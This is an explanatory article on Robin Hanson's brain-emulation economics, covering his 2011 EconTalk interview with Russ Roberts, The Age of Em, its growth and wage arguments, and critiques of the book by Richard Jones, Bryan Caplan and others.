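# Russ Roberts and Robin Hanson on Brain Emulations: EconTalk and The Age of Em

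## What did Roberts and Hanson discuss, and how does The Age of Em relate to it?

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Since at least 2008 he has written about a future in which computer copies of human brains do most of the world's work and the economy grows far faster than it ever has. Russ Roberts, also an economist, hosts the interview podcast EconTalk. They discussed Hanson's idea for an hour and a half in an episode about the "technological singularity", released on 3 January 2011. Hanson's book on the subject, *The Age of Em: Work, Love and Life when Robots Rule the Earth*, followed in June 2016.

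Roberts has interviewed economists, historians, doctors and philosophers on his Monday show, *EconTalk*, since 2006. When he interviewed Hanson in 2011, the two were colleagues at George Mason. Hanson had come to economics from the hard sciences. According to Fox Business' *Does Accelerating Technology Have to Create Dystopia?*, he has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and he used to work on artificial intelligence at NASA and the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. This background is relevant because one of Roberts's two main doubts had nothing to do with economics.

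### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, researchers would first scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and how they connect. They would then model how each type of cell turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends. Finally, a fast computer would run all the cell models together, connected as in the scan.

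Nobody has to understand how a brain produces thought for this to work, and that is much of its appeal to Hanson. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the idea is to "port" the software in a human brain to new hardware, much as a company might move an old program to a new machine. The technology writer Timothy B. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, objected to the word. Programmers port software by rewriting it, which they can do only if they understand it. What Hanson has in mind is closer to the emulators that let people play old console games on a new computer, where one machine imitates another and the game runs unchanged. (Lee thinks a brain won't allow that either.)

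The three steps need three technologies, and the order in which they mature matters. In *The Singularity and economic history*, the physicist Steve Hsu (2011) wrote that computing power would probably be sufficient before anyone managed an emulation. Hanson replied in the comments that the transition will be more disruptive if the cell models come last. He didn't explain why, but presumably computers would be cheap by then, so the first working em could be copied in very large numbers almost at once. If computers came last, the first ems would be expensive and rare, and everyone else would have some years to get used to them.

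Once one em exists, making more is easy. The book's blurb, which the podcast Economic Rockstar (2016) reprinted, describes an em that learns a job and is then copied a million times to create an army of workers. A firm that wants a million trained accountants today has to find and train a million people, but with ems it would train one and then pay for hardware to run the copies. Each copy would start with the original's memories, skills and temperament, then develop separately.

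An em's speed would depend on its computer. If the computer ran the brain's calculations 1,000 times as fast as a living brain does, the em would experience a year in just under nine hours. At that speed, an em given a week to finish a report would have about nineteen subjective years to work on it.

In an emulation economy, ems do most of the work. Hanson expects wages to fall close to subsistence, which for an em is mainly the cost of hardware, energy and cooling.

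### Three interviews and a book

Roberts had interviewed Hanson twice before the singularity episode, about health in May 2007 and about signalling in May 2008. Signalling is what people do to show others what they are like. Econlib (2008), a site from the podcast's publisher, picked out an example about dating. If the point of a date is to show that you are healthy, wealthy and intelligent, why not just bring your health records, a bank statement and your exam scores? The site's blogger also advised listeners to play the episode two or three times, because Hanson tends to move on to the next idea before listeners have absorbed the last.

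The singularity episode came out on 3 January 2011. Roberts lists it under that date, and Econlib (2011) recommended it the same day, before the blogger had listened to the 90-minute episode. Hanson (2008) had already presented the idea to a general audience in *Economics of brain emulation*, published in the proceedings of a London conference on engineering "tomorrow's people". So the book and the podcast both came from work Hanson already had under way, and the book did not grow out of the podcast.

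There appears to be no EconTalk interview about the book. Hanson is not a guest in any episode that EconTalk lists from 23 November 2015 to October 2017. Neither the podcast nor Roberts appears in *Media about The Age of Em*, the book's own list of its coverage.

Roberts returned to the subject that year with other guests. On 4 April 2016, two months before the book came out, he interviewed Richard Jones, a University of Sheffield physicist who wrote *Against Transhumanism* and who argued that uploading a brain is much less likely than its enthusiasts suggest. In November he interviewed the computer scientist David Gelernter about consciousness, and they also discussed the singularity. Anyone who remembers a 2016 EconTalk episode on uploaded minds is probably thinking of the Jones interview.

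### The episode of January 2011

The recording runs to 97 minutes, and Hanson noted that it was Roberts's longest in over two years. Roberts, in *EconTalk Archives, 2011*, describes a singularity as a sudden, large increase in the rate of growth due to technological change. This is narrower than the idea many readers will know, in which machine intelligence escapes its makers' control and nobody can predict what follows. A listener who commented at Econlib noticed that Hanson kept returning to growth rates and employment, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known writer on the singularity, is interested in nanotechnology and ultra-cheap computing.

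The conversation opens with the jumps in growth that came with farming and later with industry, which Hanson uses to argue that another jump is possible. Hsu liked this part but found little else in the episode that would be new to people who had already thought about the singularity.

Hanson argued that the next jump in growth could plausibly lead world output to double every two weeks, when at present it takes about 15 years. Doubling in 15 years means growing by a little under 5 per cent a year. If an economy doubled every two weeks for a year, it would double 26 times and end the year about 67 million times as large as it began. Hanson said only that such growth is plausible, not that it will happen, but even that is a remarkable claim for an economist.

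Hanson thought the most likely cause was brain emulation. The economist Eli Dourado observed in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* that the latter part of the discussion is about emulation and its effect on the value of labour. Lee understood Hanson to be saying that the technology would arrive within the next few decades. Hsu agreed that copying the brain was the most plausible near-term way to get artificial intelligence, because evolution has already produced the design, which is the hard part, though he thought it might well take more than 50 years. This part of the discussion has dated, because the AI systems that arrived in the following decade came from machine learning and did not require scanning a brain.

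This is also where Roberts started to push back. Hanson quotes him on two points in *Roberts On Robots*, a blog post about the interview.

One disagreement was about what a mind is. Hanson holds that a brain is a big pile of cells sending signals to each other, made of the same familiar parts as everything else, so a model that gets the parts and connections right must behave as the brain does. Roberts called this reductionist, and said that not everyone accepts that a brain is only its physical parts. "Being a religious person I'm capable of imagining something that is not observable," he said. His objection differs from that of most technical critics, such as Lee, who argued ten days later that neurons are too complicated to model accurately enough. Better models would help, at least in principle, if Lee is right, but if Roberts is right, even a perfect model of every cell could leave out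 whatever matters.

Hanson was unimpressed by the objection. He wrote that it reminded him of his arguments with Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, whom he considered too sure of himself on questions of hard science. That seems a little unfair to Roberts, since whether a mind is more than its physical parts is at least as much a question for philosophers as for physicists.

Roberts also doubted Hanson's claim that cheap robots would quickly lower wages for whatever tasks they did. He argued that some kinds of labour would complement the robots and earn more, and that there were too many secondary effects for anyone to simply assert that wages would fall. Hanson still thought wages would probably fall on balance. He considered this the easier of their two disagreements to settle, because it was a matter of standard economics, and asked other economists for their views. Within two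 days Karl Smith and Nick Rowe had responded on their own blogs, as had Hsu.

Roberts's summary ends with Hanson's case for the virtues of such a world. One listener who enjoyed the episode drew a less cheerful lesson from the history at its start. In a comment at Econlib, the listener wrote that early farmers seem to have been shorter and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers before them, so a step "forward" can leave people worse off, and that Hanson should have brought this up sooner.

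None of this made Roberts hostile. He said, "This may all sound crazy but Robin makes it actually sound plausible," and he seems to have meant it, given how long he kept Hanson talking.

### What the book added

In 97 minutes, Roberts and Hanson discussed a claim about growth and a claim about wages, and argued over whether ems are possible at all. *The Age of Em* is about what happens if they are, including where ems would live, who would get hired and what they would believe. Bryan Caplan, a George Mason economist and an admirer of Hanson's, wrote about the book for Econlib on the day of its release and suggested that it belonged to a new genre, "hard social science fiction". Writers of ordinary hard science fiction try not to break the known laws of physics, and Hanson also tries not to break those of economics and the other social sciences.

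To do this he needs something definite to reason about, so he starts with a baseline scenario, the simplest version of the em future, and works it out in detail before considering departures from it. For example, in a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson concludes that competition will push em wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware. He says this assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other. A later section of the book discusses both assumptions. An em trade union would therefore be a departure from the baseline, and a reader who thinks ems would form one knows to distrust the conclusion about wages.

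The method also turns up consequences that are less obvious than the main claim about wages, such as a change in the mix of jobs. Employers today hire fewer lawyers and more janitors than they otherwise might, partly because lawyers are expensive. That expense comes partly from a scarcity of people with the right abilities. If anyone can copy the best lawyer as cheaply as the worst, the scarcity disappears, along with most of the extra pay. Hanson concludes that an em economy would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours does in a similar situation. He also expects much less inequality in wages, though not necessarily in wealth.

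Wescott, who profiled Hanson for *The Chronicle Review*, watched him describe an em's daily life to a room of baffled undergraduates. An em looks out of its office window at sunlit spires and tree-lined boulevards, all of them virtual. The actual city is racks of computer hardware and the pipes that cool them. The em thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, and its robot body is about two millimetres tall. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson described ems' social arrangements. Copies of the same person form clans, and an em's status depends partly on how fast it runs. Ems also return to religious attitudes more typical of farming societies than of rich modern ones.

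Some of Hanson's estimates had changed since 2011. In the talk, the economy could double every month, rather than every two weeks as on EconTalk. Twelve doublings in a year would increase output about 4,000-fold, compared with 67 million-fold at the faster rate. The expected arrival of cheap ems may also have moved later. In the blurb, they arrive "within perhaps a century", while Lee understood the podcast to mean a few decades. Either growth rate would be unlike anything in economic history, so the general picture changes little, but the differences are a reason not to rely on any one of these figures.

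Caplan was delighted that Hanson had finally written a book, and he praised its defence of studying the future as seriously as historians study the past. But he thought it was hard to follow for anyone who did not already know Hanson's thinking, and said it mixed many excellent points with overconfident claims that ranged "from speculative to insane". He was most annoyed that Hanson wrote so little about the welfare of biological humans. In Hanson's scenario, they can no longer earn wages, so they live in retirement on investments that grow as fast as the em economy.

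## Why would emulations speed up growth and push down wages?

Hanson has two independent arguments for very fast growth. In the first, he extrapolates from economic history without assuming any particular technology. The second is about an economy that can manufacture its own workers, and he also uses it to explain why wages would fall.

### The argument from past growth

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson divides the human past into three growth modes, long periods of roughly steady growth. He measures growth among foragers by population because there is little other evidence.

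| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

If the next jump is the same size as one of these, the current doubling time of 15 years would fall to three months (dividing by 60) or a little under three weeks (dividing by 280). Hanson rounds the farming jump to 250 and writes "a week to a month", which doesn't follow from 15 years. The two-week doubling he described to Roberts would need a jump of about 390, bigger than either jump in the table.

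The two-week figure seems to come from an older, more technical paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), in which Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the fit he preferred, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, and we see 15 only because the changeover from farming is unfinished. He also counts the growth of animal brains before humans as a mode, which gives him three jumps in growth rate, of roughly 150, 250 and 140 times. Dividing 6.3 years by these gives 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Two weeks is therefore a fair reading of that fit, but dividing today's 15 years by the jumps in the table doesn't produce it.

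So few jumps cannot support a precise estimate of the next doubling time. Hanson's other fit in the same paper, which has four modes since the first humans, has an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the fit he preferred. Yet it puts the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. When he tried both fits on data up to 1900 only, the four-mode fit did better, implying 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, while his preferred fit implied 22-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold.

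Hanson also had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and the size of the farming jump depends on them. One is about ten thousand people in 2 million BC. The other is about half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at the midpoint of that range. The 6.3-year figure has problems too. Growth should speed up as the changeover finishes, but according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the world economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

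Open Philanthropy explains the same history without separate growth modes, saying that the economy has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. Hanson tried a smooth curve of this kind, which fitted the data badly and reached infinity in 2004. But one modeller of long-run growth, commenting on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that elaborate mathematics adds much to verbal debate when the data are this bad.

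Hanson became more careful as he revised the paper. In a version from May 2000, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the later version quoted in the Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth*, he changed this to "could see", and in an abstract he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode. The weaker wording seems about right, because the past jumps are a good reason to take the idea of another one seriously but don't show whether output would double in weeks or in years.

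### The argument from copying workers

We can't tell from history what could cause such a jump. Most inventions couldn't, because each improves only a small part of the economy. Hanson's example in IEEE Spectrum is radical nanotechnology, which would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturers, who accounted for less than a tenth of American GDP. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for workers would affect almost every part of the economy.

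If a firm keeps buying machines for the same ten workers, the first few help a lot and the fiftieth hardly helps at all. Countries face the same problem because they can build factories quickly but need about twenty years to raise and train a worker. Each new factory therefore adds less than the one before, which usually limits growth. In an em economy, factories make the workers too, so labour can grow as fast as capital.

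Hanson adds two more reasons to expect faster growth. The price of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, and if workers are computers, they get cheaper just as fast. A bigger computer industry should also improve its products faster.

He put numbers on this in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from the late 1990s that covers any machine able to do human jobs, including ems. He took a standard growth model in which 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.25 per cent. The figure for ordinary computers is 0.02 and for all other capital 0.5. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the human population grows by 1.5 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, which works out at a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. Steady growth is then:

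- Without machine workers: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year
- With machine workers: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Labour's 0.25 is now added to the computers' 0.02, so slow human population growth drops out of the sum and the fall in computer prices counts for far more. The divisor, which limits growth, shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23. It doesn't reach zero because Hanson deliberately kept some diminishing returns in the model to prevent runaway growth.

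At 45 per cent a year, the economy doubles every 18 months, which is ten times as fast as today but far slower than doubling every two weeks. If customers insist on human workers for some jobs, Hanson estimates a doubling time of 27 months. He calls these estimates conservative, and raising the shares by a fifth brings the doubling time under six months. If technology also improves with experience, the model can produce growth that never settles at a steady rate.

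Most of the speed-up comes from cheaper computers. The left-hand side is five times as large in the second sum as in the first, while the looser brake only doubles the result. If computer prices stopped falling, the second sum would come to about 4.3 per cent, no higher than in the economy Hanson started with. So in this model, being able to copy workers adds fairly little to growth unless the copies keep getting cheaper.

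At the time, Hanson thought the 18-month doubling time looked less outlandish because a projection from past growth gave a similar figure, one to two years, starting around 2025. His later projection gave a doubling time of weeks, so the two arguments now jointly support only the claim that growth would be much faster. The year 2025 has also passed without this speedup.

### Why the wage falls to the cost of an em

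Copying matters more for wages. Hanson made the case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using "upload" for what he later called an em. He imagines an em contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If the pay is well above that, the copy could even start out in debt for its hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the wage for contract lawyers falls to the least she would accept.

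Even if most ems refused, copies of the few who agreed could fill the whole market. There would be more contract lawyers than before, many of them copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work.

Suppose a job pays $60,000 a year and an em can do it for $20,000, of which $16,000 is hardware and $4,000 is energy and cooling. A firm that adds one em comes out $40,000 ahead, so it adds more, and its rivals do the same. Firms do the most valuable work first, so each extra worker is worth a little less than the last, and the wage falls. Firms stop adding copies when it reaches $20,000. If the price of hardware then halves, an em costs $12,000 a year, and firms add copies until the wage falls to that level. A human who needs $25,000 a year can't live on either wage, and an em that pays its own costs has nothing left over.

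Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage would also cover a share of the training cost and whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job. The training share would usually be tiny. If training one em costs $1 million and there are 100,000 copies, each copy's share is $10.

Roberts doubted this step. In his blog post about the interview, Hanson says he began from the textbook rule that a price usually falls when suppliers can provide almost any amount and their costs are dropping fast. He thought Roberts would probably agree about computer memory, but Roberts was reluctant to agree about wages, and didn't think that plentiful cheap immigrants lower them either. Hanson replied by imagining trillions of immigrants waiting just offshore, all willing to work for a dollar an hour. If everyone who wanted to come were let in, he argued, wages would fall to a dollar an hour. Roberts objected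 that workers with complementary skills would earn more.

History largely supports Roberts, as Hanson had acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum. Mass-produced cars hurt saddle makers and stable hands, but they raised the pay of machinists and car designers. Hanson compares jobs to a landscape with the sea rising around it. Machines do the tasks under water, and as they do them better, the tasks still on dry land become more valuable. Wages can rise for a long time this way. But much of the land may be a plateau, since one kind of brain does all of these jobs, and a machine that can nearly do one of them can nearly do the rest. A small further improvement in machines would then let them do most of the remaining jobs.

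This answers Roberts's objection well, at least for ems. A robot that can only lay bricks makes architects more valuable, but with ems, a firm can copy an architect too. The objection still holds for work that customers want a human to do, such as serving or entertaining rich people. Hanson agrees that wages for those jobs could rise.

Still, Roberts was right that nobody can simply assert the result. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and cut labour's share of income. Wages could rise or fall, because a small share of a huge output may still be more than workers earn now. The outcome depends partly on how scarce natural resources are and on the direction technology takes. In Hanson's model, wages fall with the price of computers, so they keep falling only if hardware keeps getting cheaper relative to everything else.

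### What humans would live on

A person who loses the $60,000 job might own some of the hardware that replaced it, so Hanson thinks humans could be comfortable even if almost none of them could live on a wage. Owners of land, and of businesses that make or run the machines, would grow richer about as fast as the economy grows. In his formal model, income per human can rise rapidly even as wages collapse, if humans keep a fixed share of all capital.

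As another invented example, suppose a woman has $100,000 in a fund that tracks the whole economy. If output doubles every 18 months and she spends none of the money, she has $400,000 after three years and about $10 million after ten, while her neighbour, who has no savings, still has nothing.

In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan summarises Hanson's view as being that humans will live well because they own land, capital and robots, while the robots have only their wages. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replies that the dividing line would run between capital and labour. Humans without capital would depend on wages like the robots, and would be worse off because humans cost more to keep alive. So everyone could live on capital only if ownership is spread widely before wages fall, or if governments or charities support the people who own nothing.

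Property rights also have to hold. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that machines well integrated into the economy would have no more reason to wipe humans out than short people have to murder tall ones in their sleep. But short and tall people both work, and neither group lives off rent from the other, so the comparison isn't very reassuring. One reader of Hanson's post about Roberts instead expected humans to change property laws to share out the gains, because they thought it would be politically unstable for owners to keep them all. This would rescue the neighbour, though partly at the woman's expense.

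Finally, people need to own assets that grow with the economy. Cash and old fixed-rate bonds wouldn't, and neither would shares in a firm that ems drive out of business. People's wealth wouldn't have to grow quite as fast as the economy, since even a small fraction of so much wealth would be plenty. But some prices would rise too, and Hanson expects rents in the densest em districts to be too high for most humans.

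### Growth from AI so far

Nothing like this has happened yet. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to study the data centre boom. He estimated that it had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent together with the stock market boom that accompanied it. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow by 0.6 per cent in about three hours. Spending on data centres has risen by much more than it has added to GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra money goes on imports.

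Furman doesn't expect an explosion either. He told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that growth in output per hour might rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, not to the 10 per cent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small effects so far on both jobs and productivity, and noted that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think most of the transition is probably still ahead.

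None of this is strong evidence against Hanson. Furman's estimate of 0.3 per cent covers the effects of spending on computers and leaves out productivity gains, which he calls "debatable and not large". More importantly, Hanson's claim is about machines that can replace people in nearly every job. In his model, while machines do only a few jobs, wages rise with output and growth changes slowly. If machines took over a little under 4 per cent of labour's contribution, the doubling time would fall only from 16 years to 14, because people would still have to do everything else and the number of people is limited.

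The AI boom isn't evidence for Hanson's argument either, however large the investment. A better test would be a job that machines could do from start to finish, at a lower cost than a human and with no shortage of hardware. If firms kept paying humans the old wage for that job year after year, it would count against his argument.

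## Can anyone forecast an emulation society?

Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* could be wrong about whether ems will arrive or about how they would live. The physicist Richard Jones thinks nobody alive today will become an em. Bryan Caplan says that even if somebody builds one, Hanson's conclusions don't follow.

### Could anyone build an em?

Hanson's scenario requires scanners, computers and models of brain cells that are cheap as well as good, since an em that cost more than a human's salary wouldn't lower anyone's wages. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts the arrival of all three later this century.

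Jones gives the technical version of his EconTalk case in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post he wrote on his blog, Soft Machines, after the 2014 film *Transcendence*. Unlike Roberts, he doesn't suggest that a mind is more than its physical parts, and he thinks known physics is complicated enough.

A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion connections, and he thinks scientists will probably map them all within decades. But the thinnest fibres are hundreds of nanometres across, so mapping them requires cutting the brain into very thin slices and viewing those under an electron microscope. MRI works on a living brain, but it shows detail only down to about a millimetre. The first person to become an em would therefore have to be dead, and the map would leave out the brain's electrical state and what its molecules were doing.

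The cell models worry Jones more. He compares the brain with the processor in a mobile phone. No two processors have the same arrangement of atoms, and nobody could simulate every atom in one. But an engineer can ignore the atoms and simulate the logic, because the designers made each circuit element switch cleanly between states. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect its logic to be so cleanly separated from its physical details. The brain physically changes its own connections as it learns, and the equations for one synapse (the junction between two neurons) need different numbers from the equations for the next.

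Jones also thinks the neuron is the wrong unit to simulate. An amoeba is a single cell, yet it can swim towards food and away from toxins, because its proteins change shape in response to nearby chemicals and so work as simple logic gates. Neurons evolved from cells like this and still depend on the same machinery. He concludes that a true simulation would have to include the molecules, which is beyond any computer we can foresee. He is much less sure that uploading will always be impossible, and his one argument for that, which involves quantum randomness, is by his own account very tentative.

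Jones reviewed *The Age of Em* in June 2016, and Hanson answered him in *Reply to Jones on Ems* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson says sarcastically that, by the review's reasoning, we should distrust anthropologists on foragers and economists on any society with new technology, and trust only physicists on unfamiliar situations. On the brain, he replies that evolution does design things, and that its designs follow ordinary engineering principles. Lungs and muscles are made of molecules too, but engineers can model them without tracking each one. An organ that processes signals has to protect them from everything else going on inside it, so a model needs only the few properties that carry the signal. His best evidence is that 200,000 people already had artificial ears.

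The artificial ear is weaker evidence than it seems, because it sends a rough signal to a living brain, which learns to interpret it. An em's skills would have to come from the scan, and if they depend on molecules that the scanner can't read, an em of an accountant wouldn't know accounting. Hanson accepts that scans will need a lot of chemical detail, but nobody knows how much. Still, Jones sets a higher standard than Hanson needs. He wants a simulation that accurately predicts what a particular person will do. If brains are as random as Jones says, even a perfect copy would soon do something different from the original, but an employer wouldn't care as long as the copy did the job.

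Researchers have mapped much bigger brains since then. When Jones wrote, the only complete wiring diagram was of a worm with about 300 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human has roughly 700,000 times as many as the fly.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a working model that leaves out molecules and treats every neuron as nearly the same simple unit. It correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly feed when it tastes sugar. This counts somewhat against Jones, though a feeding reflex is mostly inborn, unlike a lawyer's training. Larger simulations look less like ems. In late 2025 a team including the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons on a Japanese supercomputer. They built it from data on many mice, so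 it isn't a copy of any one of them.

Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes a brain scientist at Georgia Tech who fully expects uploading to happen one day but says "we're nowhere close". The scientist adds that an uploaded brain would need simulated senses and a simulated body.

### What if other AI comes first?

In Hanson's scenario, ems arrive before any other machine that can do most human jobs, because he expects human-level intelligence to be very hard to design. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Hanson's book on the Bayesian Investor blog, thought this was among its least certain assumptions.

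Hanson gave some of his reasoning in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said an insect's intelligence is largely its ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, even if AI researchers might think they have solved the core of what it does. If human intelligence is similar, programmers would need to work out an enormous number of tricks that a brain scan would copy all at once. He also said, three years before ChatGPT was released, that it was probably too early to put much effort into reducing the risks of advanced AI.

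Machine learning has weakened this argument a lot. The developers of large language models didn't work out the tricks one by one either. They trained a network on a vast amount of human writing, and it acquired many of the tricks that way. Today's systems are based on the loose idea of a network of neurons, but on very little else from the brain. Hanson's order now looks more likely wrong than right.

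If other AI can do the work, it isn't clear why anyone would pay for ems. Mark Bahner, a reader commenting at Econlib (2016), asked why anyone would put an em of the world's best taxi driver in a self-driving car, when a machine without feelings wouldn't mind how its owner treated it. Ems might still come later, perhaps with AI doing much of the brain research, but they would enter an economy that AI had already changed.

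Hanson's argument about wages would still hold, because it applies to any machine that can do a person's job. His predictions about clans, status and religion probably wouldn't, since they depend on the workers having human minds.

### From one machine to a whole society

Even if ems do come first, all our evidence about how societies behave comes from the past, as the political scientist Paul Musgrave points out in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson gets around this by treating ems as people in unusual circumstances. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) describes the core of the method as applying current social science to the scenario. Hanson assumes one new technology and keeps human nature as it is. He then looks at what economists and other social scientists know about people in similar conditions, picks the most likely outcome, and uses it as the starting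 point for the next question. He tries to set aside his hopes and asks what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

His prediction about cities is a good example. It goes roughly like this:

1. People crowd into cities because they are more productive near each other.
2. Traffic and long commutes limit how big a city can get.
3. Ems can meet in virtual reality without travelling, so their cities can grow much larger.
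4. Most ems end up in a handful of huge cities, or perhaps just one.
5. Cities and nations merge, and only a few huge nations matter.

Caplan went through five pages of such predictions in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It. He objected that telecommuting has done little to enlarge cities so far, and asked why virtual beings would need to live near each other. He thought the last step might produce free-trade zones but not merged nations, especially if the era lasts only a couple of years.

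Signal delay is a good answer to his question about living nearby. A signal takes about 56 thousandths of a second to make the round trip between London and New York through optical fibre. We barely notice, but to an em that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, the wait for each reply would feel like nearly a minute. If the other em were 30 kilometres away, it would feel like a third of a second. Fast ems who work together would therefore have to live close together, so the fourth step looks reasonable. The fifth is much weaker, since people don't change their political loyalties just because it would be efficient.

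Holding human nature fixed is also harder than it sounds. Hanson expects ems to make short-lived copies of themselves, called spurs, that do a task and then end. In *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, Michael Cerullo suggested that ems might see this as death, as we would. Hanson compared it to taking a drug at a party that stops you remembering the evening, where you would think you were about to forget something, not about to die. He said that people can learn to see endings in many ways, and that competition would favour ems whose view of them made them productive.

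This may be right, but it rests on an argument about competition, and human nature hardly constrains it. If ems can come to accept whatever is profitable, it is hard to see what evidence about present-day humans could count against the prediction.

Employers might also edit ems. Tom West, another commenter at Econlib, thought that anyone able to emulate a brain would understand it well enough to remove self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that you could remove while leaving the rest working. His forecast depends on ems remaining hard to redesign for some time, because once engineers can redesign them freely, social science about humans will no longer be much of a guide to how they behave.

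### How far to trust a long forecast

Suppose a forecast has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. On average, such a forecast is right for about six steps before its first error. At 80 per cent a step, the chance that all ten are right drops to about 11 per cent.

Picking the most likely outcome at each step doesn't solve this. If each of ten steps has one outcome at 60 per cent and two at 20 per cent, choosing the 60 per cent outcome every time gives the most likely single future, but the probability of that future is only 0.6 per cent.

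Many of the book's predictions don't depend on one another, so Hanson can be wrong about religion and right about city size. If he makes ten separate predictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, he should expect to get about nine right. The greater risk is an assumption that many predictions share. If ten predictions all depend on one premise that has even odds of being true, there is a 50 per cent chance that nearly all of them will fail.

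In a passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson defends the exercise by arguing that it is hard to say usefully which way to push the future without some idea of where it will go if nobody pushes. He also wanted to show how much a social scientist could say about such a world. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who has worked on brain emulation, gives a different defence in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016). He expects the book to become a classic largely because it has so much to disagree with, which will prompt others to do better.

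Hanson also proposed judging his forecasts against those of tenured social scientists given the same task, and asked Caplan to rank him. Caplan answered at Econlib that Hanson would be at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

These are good reasons to write a detailed scenario, from which readers can take the parts that seem solid, but much weaker reasons to rely on a precise figure, such as the one-month doubling time Hanson uses for most of the book.

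### Caplan's objections

Caplan made ten criticisms of the book. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson thought six were mainly about his language. But at least two of the others matter a good deal for the forecast.

Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred people whose minds are unusually well suited to the work, yet he often predicts what ems will do from what humans typically do. Caplan argues in Econlib that employers would choose the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. If so, he says, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong. Many of the predictions could be wrong at once because they depend on the same premise about who gets copied.

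Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the docility of ems doesn't matter much for most of the book. That is fair for city size or hardware costs, but less convincing for politics, leisure and religion, where personality matters a lot.

Caplan also thinks employers would treat ems as slaves. In Bet On It, he suggests that an employer could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out how much they can do, then demand the same from all the others. Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and wrote in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that he still couldn't find a reason to expect all ems to be slaves. He argues that threats of pain work only for the most routine physical labour. Caplan replies that the research on motivation covers workers who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't, worked extremely hard.

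Whoever is right about motivation, Roberts and Hanson fundamentally disagree about whether ems would be free to leave. Standard economics can't answer that question, which depends on law and politics.

Caplan's other serious objection is to the growth rate. Hanson extrapolates from past growth modes, but he also argues from 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Hanson infers that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself in weeks or a few months.

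Caplan replied that zoning rules alone could prevent this, as could shortages of natural resources. He added that humans would have to do whatever ems did badly, and would do it at human speed. When Hanson pointed out that people could have said the same before farming or industry, Caplan answered in Econlib (2016) that doubling every month means overcoming obstacles at an ever faster rate. He could believe in a 1 per cent chance of ems within a century, but he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that ems, if they arrived, would make the economy double monthly.

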